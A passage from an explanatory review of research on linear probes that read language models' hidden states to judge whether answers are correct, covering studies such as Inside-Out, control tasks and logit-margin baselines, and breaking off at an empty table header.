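The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model answered without any. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. They suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result on CREAK, where the original model's output was barely better than guessing. Both models are also very weak by current standards.

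### Reading the word "Hartford"

The studies so far mostly used sentences or answer options that the researchers supplied. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions in their own words, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark.

How well a probe worked depended on which token it read. A model asked for the capital of Connecticut may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." Earlier probes typically read the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad and colleagues instead read the tokens that carry the answer, here "Hartford", which they located using a language model. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, the AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the answer.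 The best score based on logits had an AUC of 0.75. The differences were smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with AUCs of 0.81 at the end of the response, 0.83 at the answer and 0.79 for the logits.

A probe applied at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, already reached an AUC of 0.76. At that point it can only predict whether the model will succeed, which it could do largely by separating easy questions from hard ones. Question difficulty may also explain some of the 0.85. Comparing several answers to the same question removes this advantage, because the question is equally hard for all of them.

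### Caerleon, 29; Blaenavon, 1

For this comparison, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and sorted the questions by the pattern of the answers. Apart from refusals, there were four main types:

- **Consistently correct.** The model is right at least half the time.
- **Consistently incorrect.** The same wrong answer appears at least half the time. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the right answer, once.
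- **Two competing answers.** A right and a wrong answer appear about equally often. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, Mistral answered "Q" 15 times and "X" 15 times, although Texas has an X.
- **Many answers.** More than ten different answers appear. Asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, Mistral gave over 20 names, including the right one, Frederick Forsyth, once.

A probe could partly predict the type from a single greedy answer. In Mistral, it identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUC of 0.84, but those the model consistently got wrong with an AUC of only 0.67. Scattered guessing was therefore easier to detect from internal states than a repeated mistake.

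The researchers then used the correctness probe to choose one of the 30 answers. The table gives the share of TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct got right under each way of choosing:

| Questions | Greedy answer | Random sample | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
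| Consistently incorrect, but right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Many answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

The paper's best-known result is the rise from 11% to 53%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct shows a similar rise, from 12% to 43%. In these cases the model usually gives a wrong answer, even though its hidden states favour the right answer once that answer has been generated.

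The gain is easy to overstate because the researchers selected these questions for being ones the model usually gets wrong. The greedy answer was therefore bound to do badly, and the most frequent answer is wrong by definition. A random sample, at 15%, is a fairer comparison, but its score is also lowered by how often the wrong answer appears. For the Welsh town, a random sample is right one time in 30, whereas a coin toss between the two names would be right half the time. The comparison does not include a rule like the coin toss, which ignores how often each answer appears. Such a rule would do worse on questions with more than two different answers, so it probably would not explain the whole gain.

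Over all questions, the probe's choice beats the most frequent answer by only 4 percentage points, partly because it picks wrong answers on some questions the model mostly gets right. For Mistral without instruction training, the probe gave no overall gain (62%, against 63% for greedy answers). On that model's consistently incorrect questions, the probe reached 27%, not far above the 20% for a random sample. The design also requires the model to produce the right answer at least once in 30 attempts. The next section covers a stricter test, which ranks many candidate answers to one question, once from hidden states and once from output probabilities.

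### Born in Chicago

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu and later lived in Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but its answer draws on a real association. A model that gives "Portland" as the birthplace of an obscure person may have no association to draw on. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly detect whether an answer draws on such an association, and so fail on errors like the Chicago one.

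They turned 12,293 facts from the database Wikidata into sentences for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the tokens of the subject's name and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

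A probe on the last token's hidden state separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral. For associated errors, the AUCs fell to 0.69 and 0.63. The probability of the answer did no better than chance on associated errors, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.46.

Training Llama to decline to answer ran into the same difficulty. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

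Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. Associated errors are selected for depending on the subject's name at least as strongly as a typical correct answer does, which removes an easy cue for the probe. This makes the test useful, because an AUC of 0.69 without that cue means that some information about correctness remains, though far less than the usual results suggest. A better-placed probe might recover more, since this one read only the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues generally found middle to later layers best and the answer's own tokens most informative.

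The distinction matters for facts that models fail to express, because a probe that flags "Portland" may only have detected a guess, and the weights may hold no birthplace for that person. They are much more likely to hold Obama's. Only about 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but these were concentrated on well-known subjects. The paper's figures imply a share of about 29% among subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. Probes therefore seem to work worst on many of the errors where the model probably holds the right answer, and best on errors where it may not hold one.

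### More plausible falsehoods

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested the early probes on more realistic errors. They first reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results closely. They then replaced the false statements with ones that were plausible to the model, and left out facts the model seemed not to have learned. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy at the best layer fell from 83% on the original statements to 77% on the new ones. So the implausibility of the original false statements explains only a small part of the original result.

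The larger drop came with the models' own answers. Servedio and colleagues sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. The probes' average accuracy on these questions was only 55% to 59%. Telling easy questions from hard ones gives a probe little help on this set, so the low accuracy suggests that such help contributes to probes' accuracy elsewhere.

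The hidden states may still contain the information. These probes read the last token of each answer sentence in two older models, whereas Orgad and colleagues read the answer itself. On questions with two competing answers, the closest match in their experiment, their probe chose correctly 78% of the time. Their probe had to find only one good answer among 30, which is easier than classifying every answer, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

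### One truth signal or many

If a network had a single internal marker for truth, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets, including trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and common-sense puzzles. Most transferred probes had an AUC above 0.5, but the researchers counted reversed rankings as successes, so an AUC of 0.3 became 0.7. The transferred probes also did little better than the logits alone. Most of the exceptions were transfers between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions.

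*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports the same pattern for seven datasets. The probes' directions were largely at right angles to each other, so moving a hidden state along one would barely change another probe's score. The probes' failure to transfer is stronger evidence than the angles, because many different directions can separate the same groups in a space with thousands of dimensions.

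Other evidence points to a more general signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained only on simple statements also worked on negations, other logical variations and question answering, if the model was capable enough. Poulis and colleagues describe this transfer as strong for the logical variations but weaker for datasets such as TriviaQA.

Their own experiments suggest that the amount of processing a statement requires matters as well as its subject. Judging "The city of Paris is in France" takes one fact, while judging whether exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany takes the same kind of fact plus counting. Probes could decode the truth of the counting statements only much later in the network, at about the same depth as for arithmetic, and the probe directions were less stable across layers. Asking the model to judge whether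 a statement was correct also changed the direction of the probe and could improve transfer between factual tasks.

The evidence supports only a fairly narrow general truth signal. In sufficiently capable models, from about the middle layers onwards, a single direction can separate plain true statements from false ones across topics and across negation. It becomes unreliable when the model has to compute the answer, and it may not work on the model's own errors. A probe using this direction might well rank "The capital of Australia is Canberra" above the same sentence with "Lisbon". Ranking it above the version with "Sydney" is harder, because Sydney is associated with Australia.

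## Ranking candidate answers from the inside and from the outside

Testing whether a probe can rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", and not only above "Lisbon", requires many plausible answers to the same question. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues score each answer twice, once from the model's hidden states and once from its output probabilities.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a question has a list of candidate answers, some correct and some incorrect. Each correct answer forms a pair with each incorrect one. A scoring method gives every candidate a number, and K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

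K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

Random scores give a K of about 0.5. K is the AUC computed within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure rather than half a success. The stricter measure, K\*, is 1 if the method ranks every pair correctly and 0 otherwise, so its average over many questions is the share of questions with a perfect ranking. In the full definition, K is an average over all phrasings of the question, and K\* requires a perfect ranking for every phrasing.

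Because every pair counts, a model gets full credit only if it ranks every name for the right answer above every wrong answer. A model that ranks "New York City" first but "NYC" below "Boston" has a K\* of 0.

K makes the earlier definition of hidden knowledge exact. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its hidden states (an internal score) gives a higher average K over those facts than every score computed from its output probabilities (an external score), by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every possible external score, so the researchers chose three.

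### Three scores from the outside

- **Answer probability** is the product of token probabilities described earlier.
- **Length-normalised probability** is the *n*th root of that product for an answer with *n* tokens, which makes long answers less of a disadvantage. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.25 gets 0.5.
- **P(True)** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model the question with a proposed answer and asks it to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when "A" and "B" are the only options.

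The first two scores measure how readily the model would produce an answer, while P(True) measures how it judges one, and the two can conflict. *RankAlign* (2025) examines this mismatch, known as the generator-validator gap, with pairs of prompts such as "A poodle is a kind of" and "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates factual errors into generation failures and verification failures.

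P(True) depends only on the logit margin of "A" over "B", so a uniform bias towards "A", like the one towards YES described earlier, would not lower K.

The internal score is the probability of correctness that a linear probe gives after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, they ended up with six candidates. Two were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs:

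| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
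| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them. Adjusting for length makes the ranking worse because it lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" much higher, above three wrong answers and tied with "BMW Group", but it ranks "Volvo" above only two wrong answers.

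The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K\* is 1. But K and K\* measure only the order of the candidates, not the probe's confidence. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 0.5, so with the usual cut-off it would have classified all six answers as wrong. "Volvo" leads "BMW Group" by only 0.015.

The result also depends on which candidates are in the list. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four methods would have ranked them correctly. Gekhman and colleagues therefore take most of the wrong answers from the model's own output, which includes plausible errors such as "BMW".

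### A thousand answers to each question

The main experiment used versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions. Each model answered about 1,700 questions based on Wikidata, which asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which record label represents an artist, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four relations because each normally has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out capitals because there are only about 200 to choose from, and birthplaces because a city and a country could both be right.

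For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. They used Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, to compare every answer with the one in the database (the reference answer). For 64% of the questions, the generated answers did not include the reference answer, so they added it to the candidates.

This step puts answer probability at a disadvantage, because the model generates all the wrong candidates but hardly ever generates the added answer. Ranking by answer probability is therefore almost certain to do poorly on many questions. P(True) is the more informative comparison, because a model can judge an answer to be correct even if it would never have produced it.

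The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. They paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A probe trained on whatever a model answers, without such pairs, may instead learn which questions the model can answer, which does not help to rank several answers to the same question.

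The probe could also have learned facts from its training data instead of reading them from the model. To prevent this, the researchers used different people, products and companies in the training and test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, without the model's hidden states. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers were right 49% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while the probe was right 64% of the time. The probe therefore probably didn't rely on memorised training facts, but 64% is a modest accuracy for judging single answers.

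### The size of the gap

The probe had a higher average K than any external score for all three models and all four relations, and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K\*. On average, the probe's K was 57% higher than the best external score for Gemma, 48% higher for Mistral and 14% higher for Llama, which gives the paper's overall figure of 40%.

These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a gap of 40%, although it is only 20 percentage points. Since K cannot exceed 1, a gap of 57% means that Gemma's best external score averaged at most about 0.64, which is not far above what random scores would give.

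P(True) was the best external score in every case, so the gap is the probe's lead over the model's own assessment of an answer. The gap is small for Llama because Llama is fairly accurate when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The probe's lead over Llama's other two scores is considerably larger. Without P(True), the researchers would have credited the same Llama model with much more hidden knowledge.

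The three scores are only a sample of the possible ones. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly, but there are many other ways to ask a model whether an answer is right. A different wording or a few worked examples might bring Gemma's P(True) closer to its probe. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers and P(True) used none. A fairer comparison would use a small classifier trained on the same labels but given only output probabilities. On a different task, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that most of the apparent hidden knowledge was already in the output logits.

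Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because a better probe might rank the answers more accurately. This holds for the internal score, but a better external score might also exist, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

The effect of model size on the gap is also unclear. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, using 200 sampled answers per question, the average gap in K was 12.5%. This is close to the 14% for Llama, a model about a quarter of the size, so size alone does not explain the much larger gaps in Mistral and Gemma. The experiment did not include frontier models. Calderon and colleagues found that those models also fail to recall facts they store, but behavioural tests cannot show whether a probe would rank answers better than the models' own judgement.

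### Right answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The most surprising result is that for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced it once.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a model answers wrongly or says it is unsure, the correct answer is often among its high-probability candidates. By contrast, most of the answers in the 9% must be very unlikely, because even an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. Taking somewhat more samples would probably not help. For questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability that the samples covered.

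The researchers also give a stricter count, 7.2% of all questions, which includes only those where the model produced no correct answer in any wording, the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and the probe's K\* was 1. The drop from 9% probably comes from leaving out questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model produced "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". The probability requirement can hardly explain the drop, because an answer with a probability of 1% has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. The questions in the stricter count make up about one in eight of those with no correct sample.

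Chance is probably not the main explanation. Judging by the paper's figures, questions about spouses had more than 200 different candidates on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. But some lists are as short as Volvo's, so chance must account for a few cases.

The probe could also have learned to recognise answers to which the model assigns high probability. In its training data, the right answers came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from high-temperature sampling, so the right ones tended to be more probable. But this would make the probe rank never-sampled answers lower, so it can't explain why the probe ranked such answers first.

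The reference answer might also stand out for a reason unrelated to its truth. It is the only candidate that did not come from the model. It also has the standard form of a database entry, as did the right answers in the probe's training data, which had to match the database exactly. A probe that partly favours clean, complete names might prefer it to a candidate such as "BMW engines". The text-only classifiers' failure is some evidence against this, although they might miss a cue that is easier to read from the hidden states. A direct test, which the experiment did not include, would add wrong names that the model had also never produced, such as another bus manufacturer. If the probe often ranked those first too, the 9% would be weak evidence of stored facts.

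The count also depends on the grading. The researchers checked 540 answers that Qwen2.5 had marked as wrong and found no grading errors, but this is still compatible with an error rate of about half a percent. With hundreds of candidates per question, some questions counted as having no correct sample could have one that the grader missed.

"Never" also applies only to one phrasing of each question and one set of instructions, although the definition of K covers every phrasing. The instructions told the model to return just the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that a carefully designed prompt might have worked much better. The gains from thinking described earlier support this possibility, since Gekhman and colleagues measured them partly on questions about the same four relations. The gains were largest in the models that were least accurate without thinking, which the researchers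 interpret as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. However, those experiments do not show which answers a probe would have ranked first.

*Inside-Out* suggests two possible reasons why a model might give almost no probability to an answer that its hidden states seem to favour. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may concentrate probability on a single answer and push the probability of other, previously plausible answers close to zero. This training may also reward a fluent style more than accuracy. Both remain hypotheses. All the models in the main experiment had already gone through this training, so a natural next step would be to compare them with versions from before it.

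### From better rankings to better answers

Like Orgad and colleagues, who let a probe choose among 30 sampled answers, the researchers let theirs choose among all 1,000. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
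| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's choice | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's choice, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's choice is right 2.5 percentage points more often than the greedy answer, a relative improvement of about 12%. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gives more than a third of that gain without a probe. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score by K, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain requires access to hidden states.

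Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains only one percentage point in accuracy. The gap in K is relative to P(True), while the gain in accuracy is relative to greedy decoding. Choosing one answer is also harder than ranking pairs. If a probe ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, a single right answer has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of beating 20 wrong ones. At 95%, the chance is still only 36%.

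A method with a higher K can even make a worse choice. Suppose a question has two right and three wrong answers, which form six right-wrong pairs. A method that ranks them right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right has a K of 3/6 and chooses a right answer. A method that ranks them wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong has a K of 4/6 but chooses a wrong one.

Adding the reference answer to the candidates raises the probe's average accuracy to 32.0%. This requires someone to know the answer already, so it isn't a usable method. Gekhman and colleagues see the gain as improvement that is out of reach because the models don't generate the right candidates. The figure probably overstates that improvement, since a method that generated more right answers would also generate new wrong ones, which the probe would have to reject.

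The bottom row of the table shows that the models produced a right answer at least once on 44.3% of the questions. The probe's top-ranked answer was right on only 23.7%. So on about a fifth of all questions, the probe ranked a wrong answer first even though a right one was among the samples. That is almost three times as many questions as in the strict count of answers that never came up. Some of the right answers that the probe ranked lower were probably lucky guesses among hundreds of different names, so there may have been no stored fact for it to detect.

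## Control experiments on what probes add to the model's own outputs

A probe can predict correctness without finding anything the model fails to express. It may have picked up the style of correct answers, learned which questions are hard, or memorised its training labels. It may also use information about correctness that the output probabilities already contain. In *Inside-Out*, classifiers given only the text did no better than guessing, so style is unlikely to explain how the probe ranked short factual answers. The other explanations need separate controls.

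### Random tags for words

A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labels, including meaningless ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this into a measure of memorisation. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which every word had a tag drawn at random. If "cat" drew tag 17, the correct output for "cat" was 17 in every sentence. ELMo never learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

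selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but gave the probe much more capacity to memorise.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which reads a property by prompting the model, scored 74.5% on random tags, even though other tests in the paper had suggested that the method learns little by itself. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states. Labels that take more effort to learn get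 a worse score.

Researchers still adapt control tasks to new probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a reasoning run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. As a control, they shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. In the main analysis, all 50 real probes beat their controls, with AUC higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen.

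A control task can show that a probe detects information the model actually encodes, but not that this information is missing from the model's output, because the task does not measure the output.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli made that comparison in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the source of the earlier example of a model judging every conclusion valid. The model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), judged 600 valid conclusions and 600 foils, from 30 types of proof written out for 20 subjects each. Most foils reversed a statement, but some swapped two nouns and so had exactly the same words as the valid conclusion.

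Besides these 1,200 items, the model answered YES to another 503 foils that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Yet a linear probe separated valid conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained the probe on 29 types of proof and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each type in turn, so it could not succeed by memorising particular proofs.

By the standards of many earlier studies, this would be a striking case of hidden knowledge. But the logit margin of YES over NO, which requires no probe, already had an AUC of 0.887. Four invented margins show how a model can rank conclusions well and still give the same answer to all of them:

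| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with cut-off at 0 | Answer with cut-off at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 4.0 | YES | YES |
| B | Yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| C | No | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| D | No | 1.9 | YES | NO |

The order is perfect, so the AUC is 1.0, but greedy decoding uses a cut-off of zero and is right only half the time. A cut-off of 3 makes every answer right. In the real data, about 11% of the valid-foil pairs were in the wrong order, so no cut-off could make every answer right. The fitted cut-off that raised accuracy to 81% was about 2.9. The researchers again fitted it on 29 types of proof and tested it on the remaining one. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off, and using it requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

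The probe was right 89.8% of the time on the same items, so the cut-off closes most but not all of the gap. Villuri and colleagues also checked whether training the model to be an assistant had caused the bias towards YES. Before that training, the model already answered YES to nearly everything, with margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

### What four worked examples do

People often improve a model's answers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. If the cut-off is the main problem, examples that include both answers could help by making the model less inclined to say YES, even if they teach it nothing about logic.

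Villuri and colleagues measured the margins on 1,120 items with and without four worked examples. Adding the examples reduced the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01. The AUC of the margins hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, but accuracy rose from 50% to about 82%, almost the same accuracy as with the fitted cut-off.

This is good evidence that the examples worked mainly by recalibration, at least in this model. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79, whereas a uniform shift would give 1.0, so the examples also reordered items, but the ranking as a whole barely improved. Letting the model reason at length did better, with an accuracy of 90.2%. No new cut-off on the original margins could reach that accuracy, so reasoning probably adds computation.

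The researchers then tested five models with different question wordings, answer labels and option orders. In the 90 set-ups with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance, no matter how well the margins ranked the items. The right cut-off depends on the prompt, and a cut-off fitted to one wording worked only partly for another.

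Recalibration failed in the other 30 set-ups, where the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as "B" for a valid conclusion. With one order of the options, the margins of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking that no cut-off can correct. P(True), the best external score in *Inside-Out*, also requires the model to answer with a letter. Some low P(True) scores might therefore come from difficulty with the letters, but that experiment didn't test this.

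### Larger models

The probe's advantage shrank in larger models of the same family:

| Measure | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

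The drop in the first row occurred because the 8-billion-parameter model failed to follow the answer format in 113 responses, which contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who read only the model's text might mistake this for the larger model being worse at logic.

The advantage of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero, but it can still matter on individual items. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 items wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63% of them. Both AUCs are close to their maximum, which leaves little room for a difference, so the shrinking gap is weaker evidence about harder tasks, where neither the probe nor the margin would be near-perfect.

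### Mazes without clues

The probe partly detected whether a conclusion sounded plausible. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the model's input, making it impossible to judge whether the conclusion followed from them, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the correct premises. Plausibility helped little on foils that used the same words with the roles swapped, where the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

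A second task removed plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model judges whether the ant ends at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The model apparently could not work out the endpoint. The probe's low AUC is therefore reassuring, because a high one would have meant that the probe was detecting something other than a verdict.

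On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The paper gives the difference as 0.118, the probe's largest advantage in any task, and it came in the task best protected against surface clues. The paper's conclusion that hidden information is "real but thin" rests instead on the logic task, where the probe's advantages were smaller. The larger difference comes from one small model that could only partly do the task, but it suggests that the output logits sometimes leave out a meaningful part of what a probe can find.

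### When the answer's text gives it away

Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most studies test probes for correctness. Two other language models graded the conclusions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a classifier that saw only ten features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness on new types of proof with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone could spot without the hidden states.

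The grading method mattered too. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of answers as strictly correct, compared with 5.5% for the model judges. Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's length and wording, so a probe can predict these grades from those features and appear to detect correctness, even when tested on new types of proof.

These results do not transfer directly to trivia. "Caerleon" and "Blaenavon" are both complete answers of similar length, and nothing in their form shows which town became a World Heritage Site. For longer answers and reasoning, a text baseline is essential.

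Question difficulty is harder to rule out. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a small model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

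Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had detected more than difficulty. But a language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the information was visible in the text to a trained reader.

### From logic to facts

Verifying a logical conclusion differs from factual recall because the premises are in the prompt, so the model needs no particular fact from its weights. Verification also has only two possible answers, whereas an open question has no single cut-off to move. Lowering the logit of "Sydney" would help when the question asks for the capital of Australia, but would hurt when it asks for the largest city.

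Nor can a misplaced cut-off explain the average gap of 40% in *Inside-Out*, since K depends only on how a score ranks the candidates.

Other studies have measured how much hidden states add to what is available outside the model, with mixed results:

- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used output-side information. On multiple-choice questions, AUC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it rose by at most 0.004, but the original predictor was already close to perfect there.
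- Across 14 models, Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average. Readers of the output could not recover the remainder.
- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better, which was within the noise.
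- *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics from hidden states more accurately than the language model did in its text, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The comparison was with the written number, however, so some of the gain might come from correcting a consistent bias, as the fitted cut-off did for YES.

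These results suggest that the output or the question usually contains much of what probes read, but not always all of it. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained probes on the final logits of models that answer questions about images. The logits of "yes" and "no" contained mostly information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the image was. Probes given more of the top logits could also recover details that the question had not mentioned, sometimes as well as probes given compressed versions of the full hidden states. An external score that uses only the probability of one answer could therefore miss much of the information in the logits.

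### Can another model's hidden states do the same job?

A probe that mainly detects difficult questions should work almost as well on the hidden states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each question, a probe used the hidden state at the last token, before any answer, to predict whether a particular model would answer correctly. They trained one probe on that model's own hidden states and others on the states of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search and comparison.

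On the full question sets, a model's own hidden states rarely predicted its success better than another model's did. Gemma's states had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best external predictor of the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better. Llama's and Qwen's states had no reliable advantage.

This comparison has a flaw, which gives the paper its title. Any two of the models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly will usually be right about Llama too. To remove this shortcut, Ashuach and colleagues tested the unchanged probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with a model's own states than with the best external ones. The ranges cover three factual datasets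 and two mathematical ones.

| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
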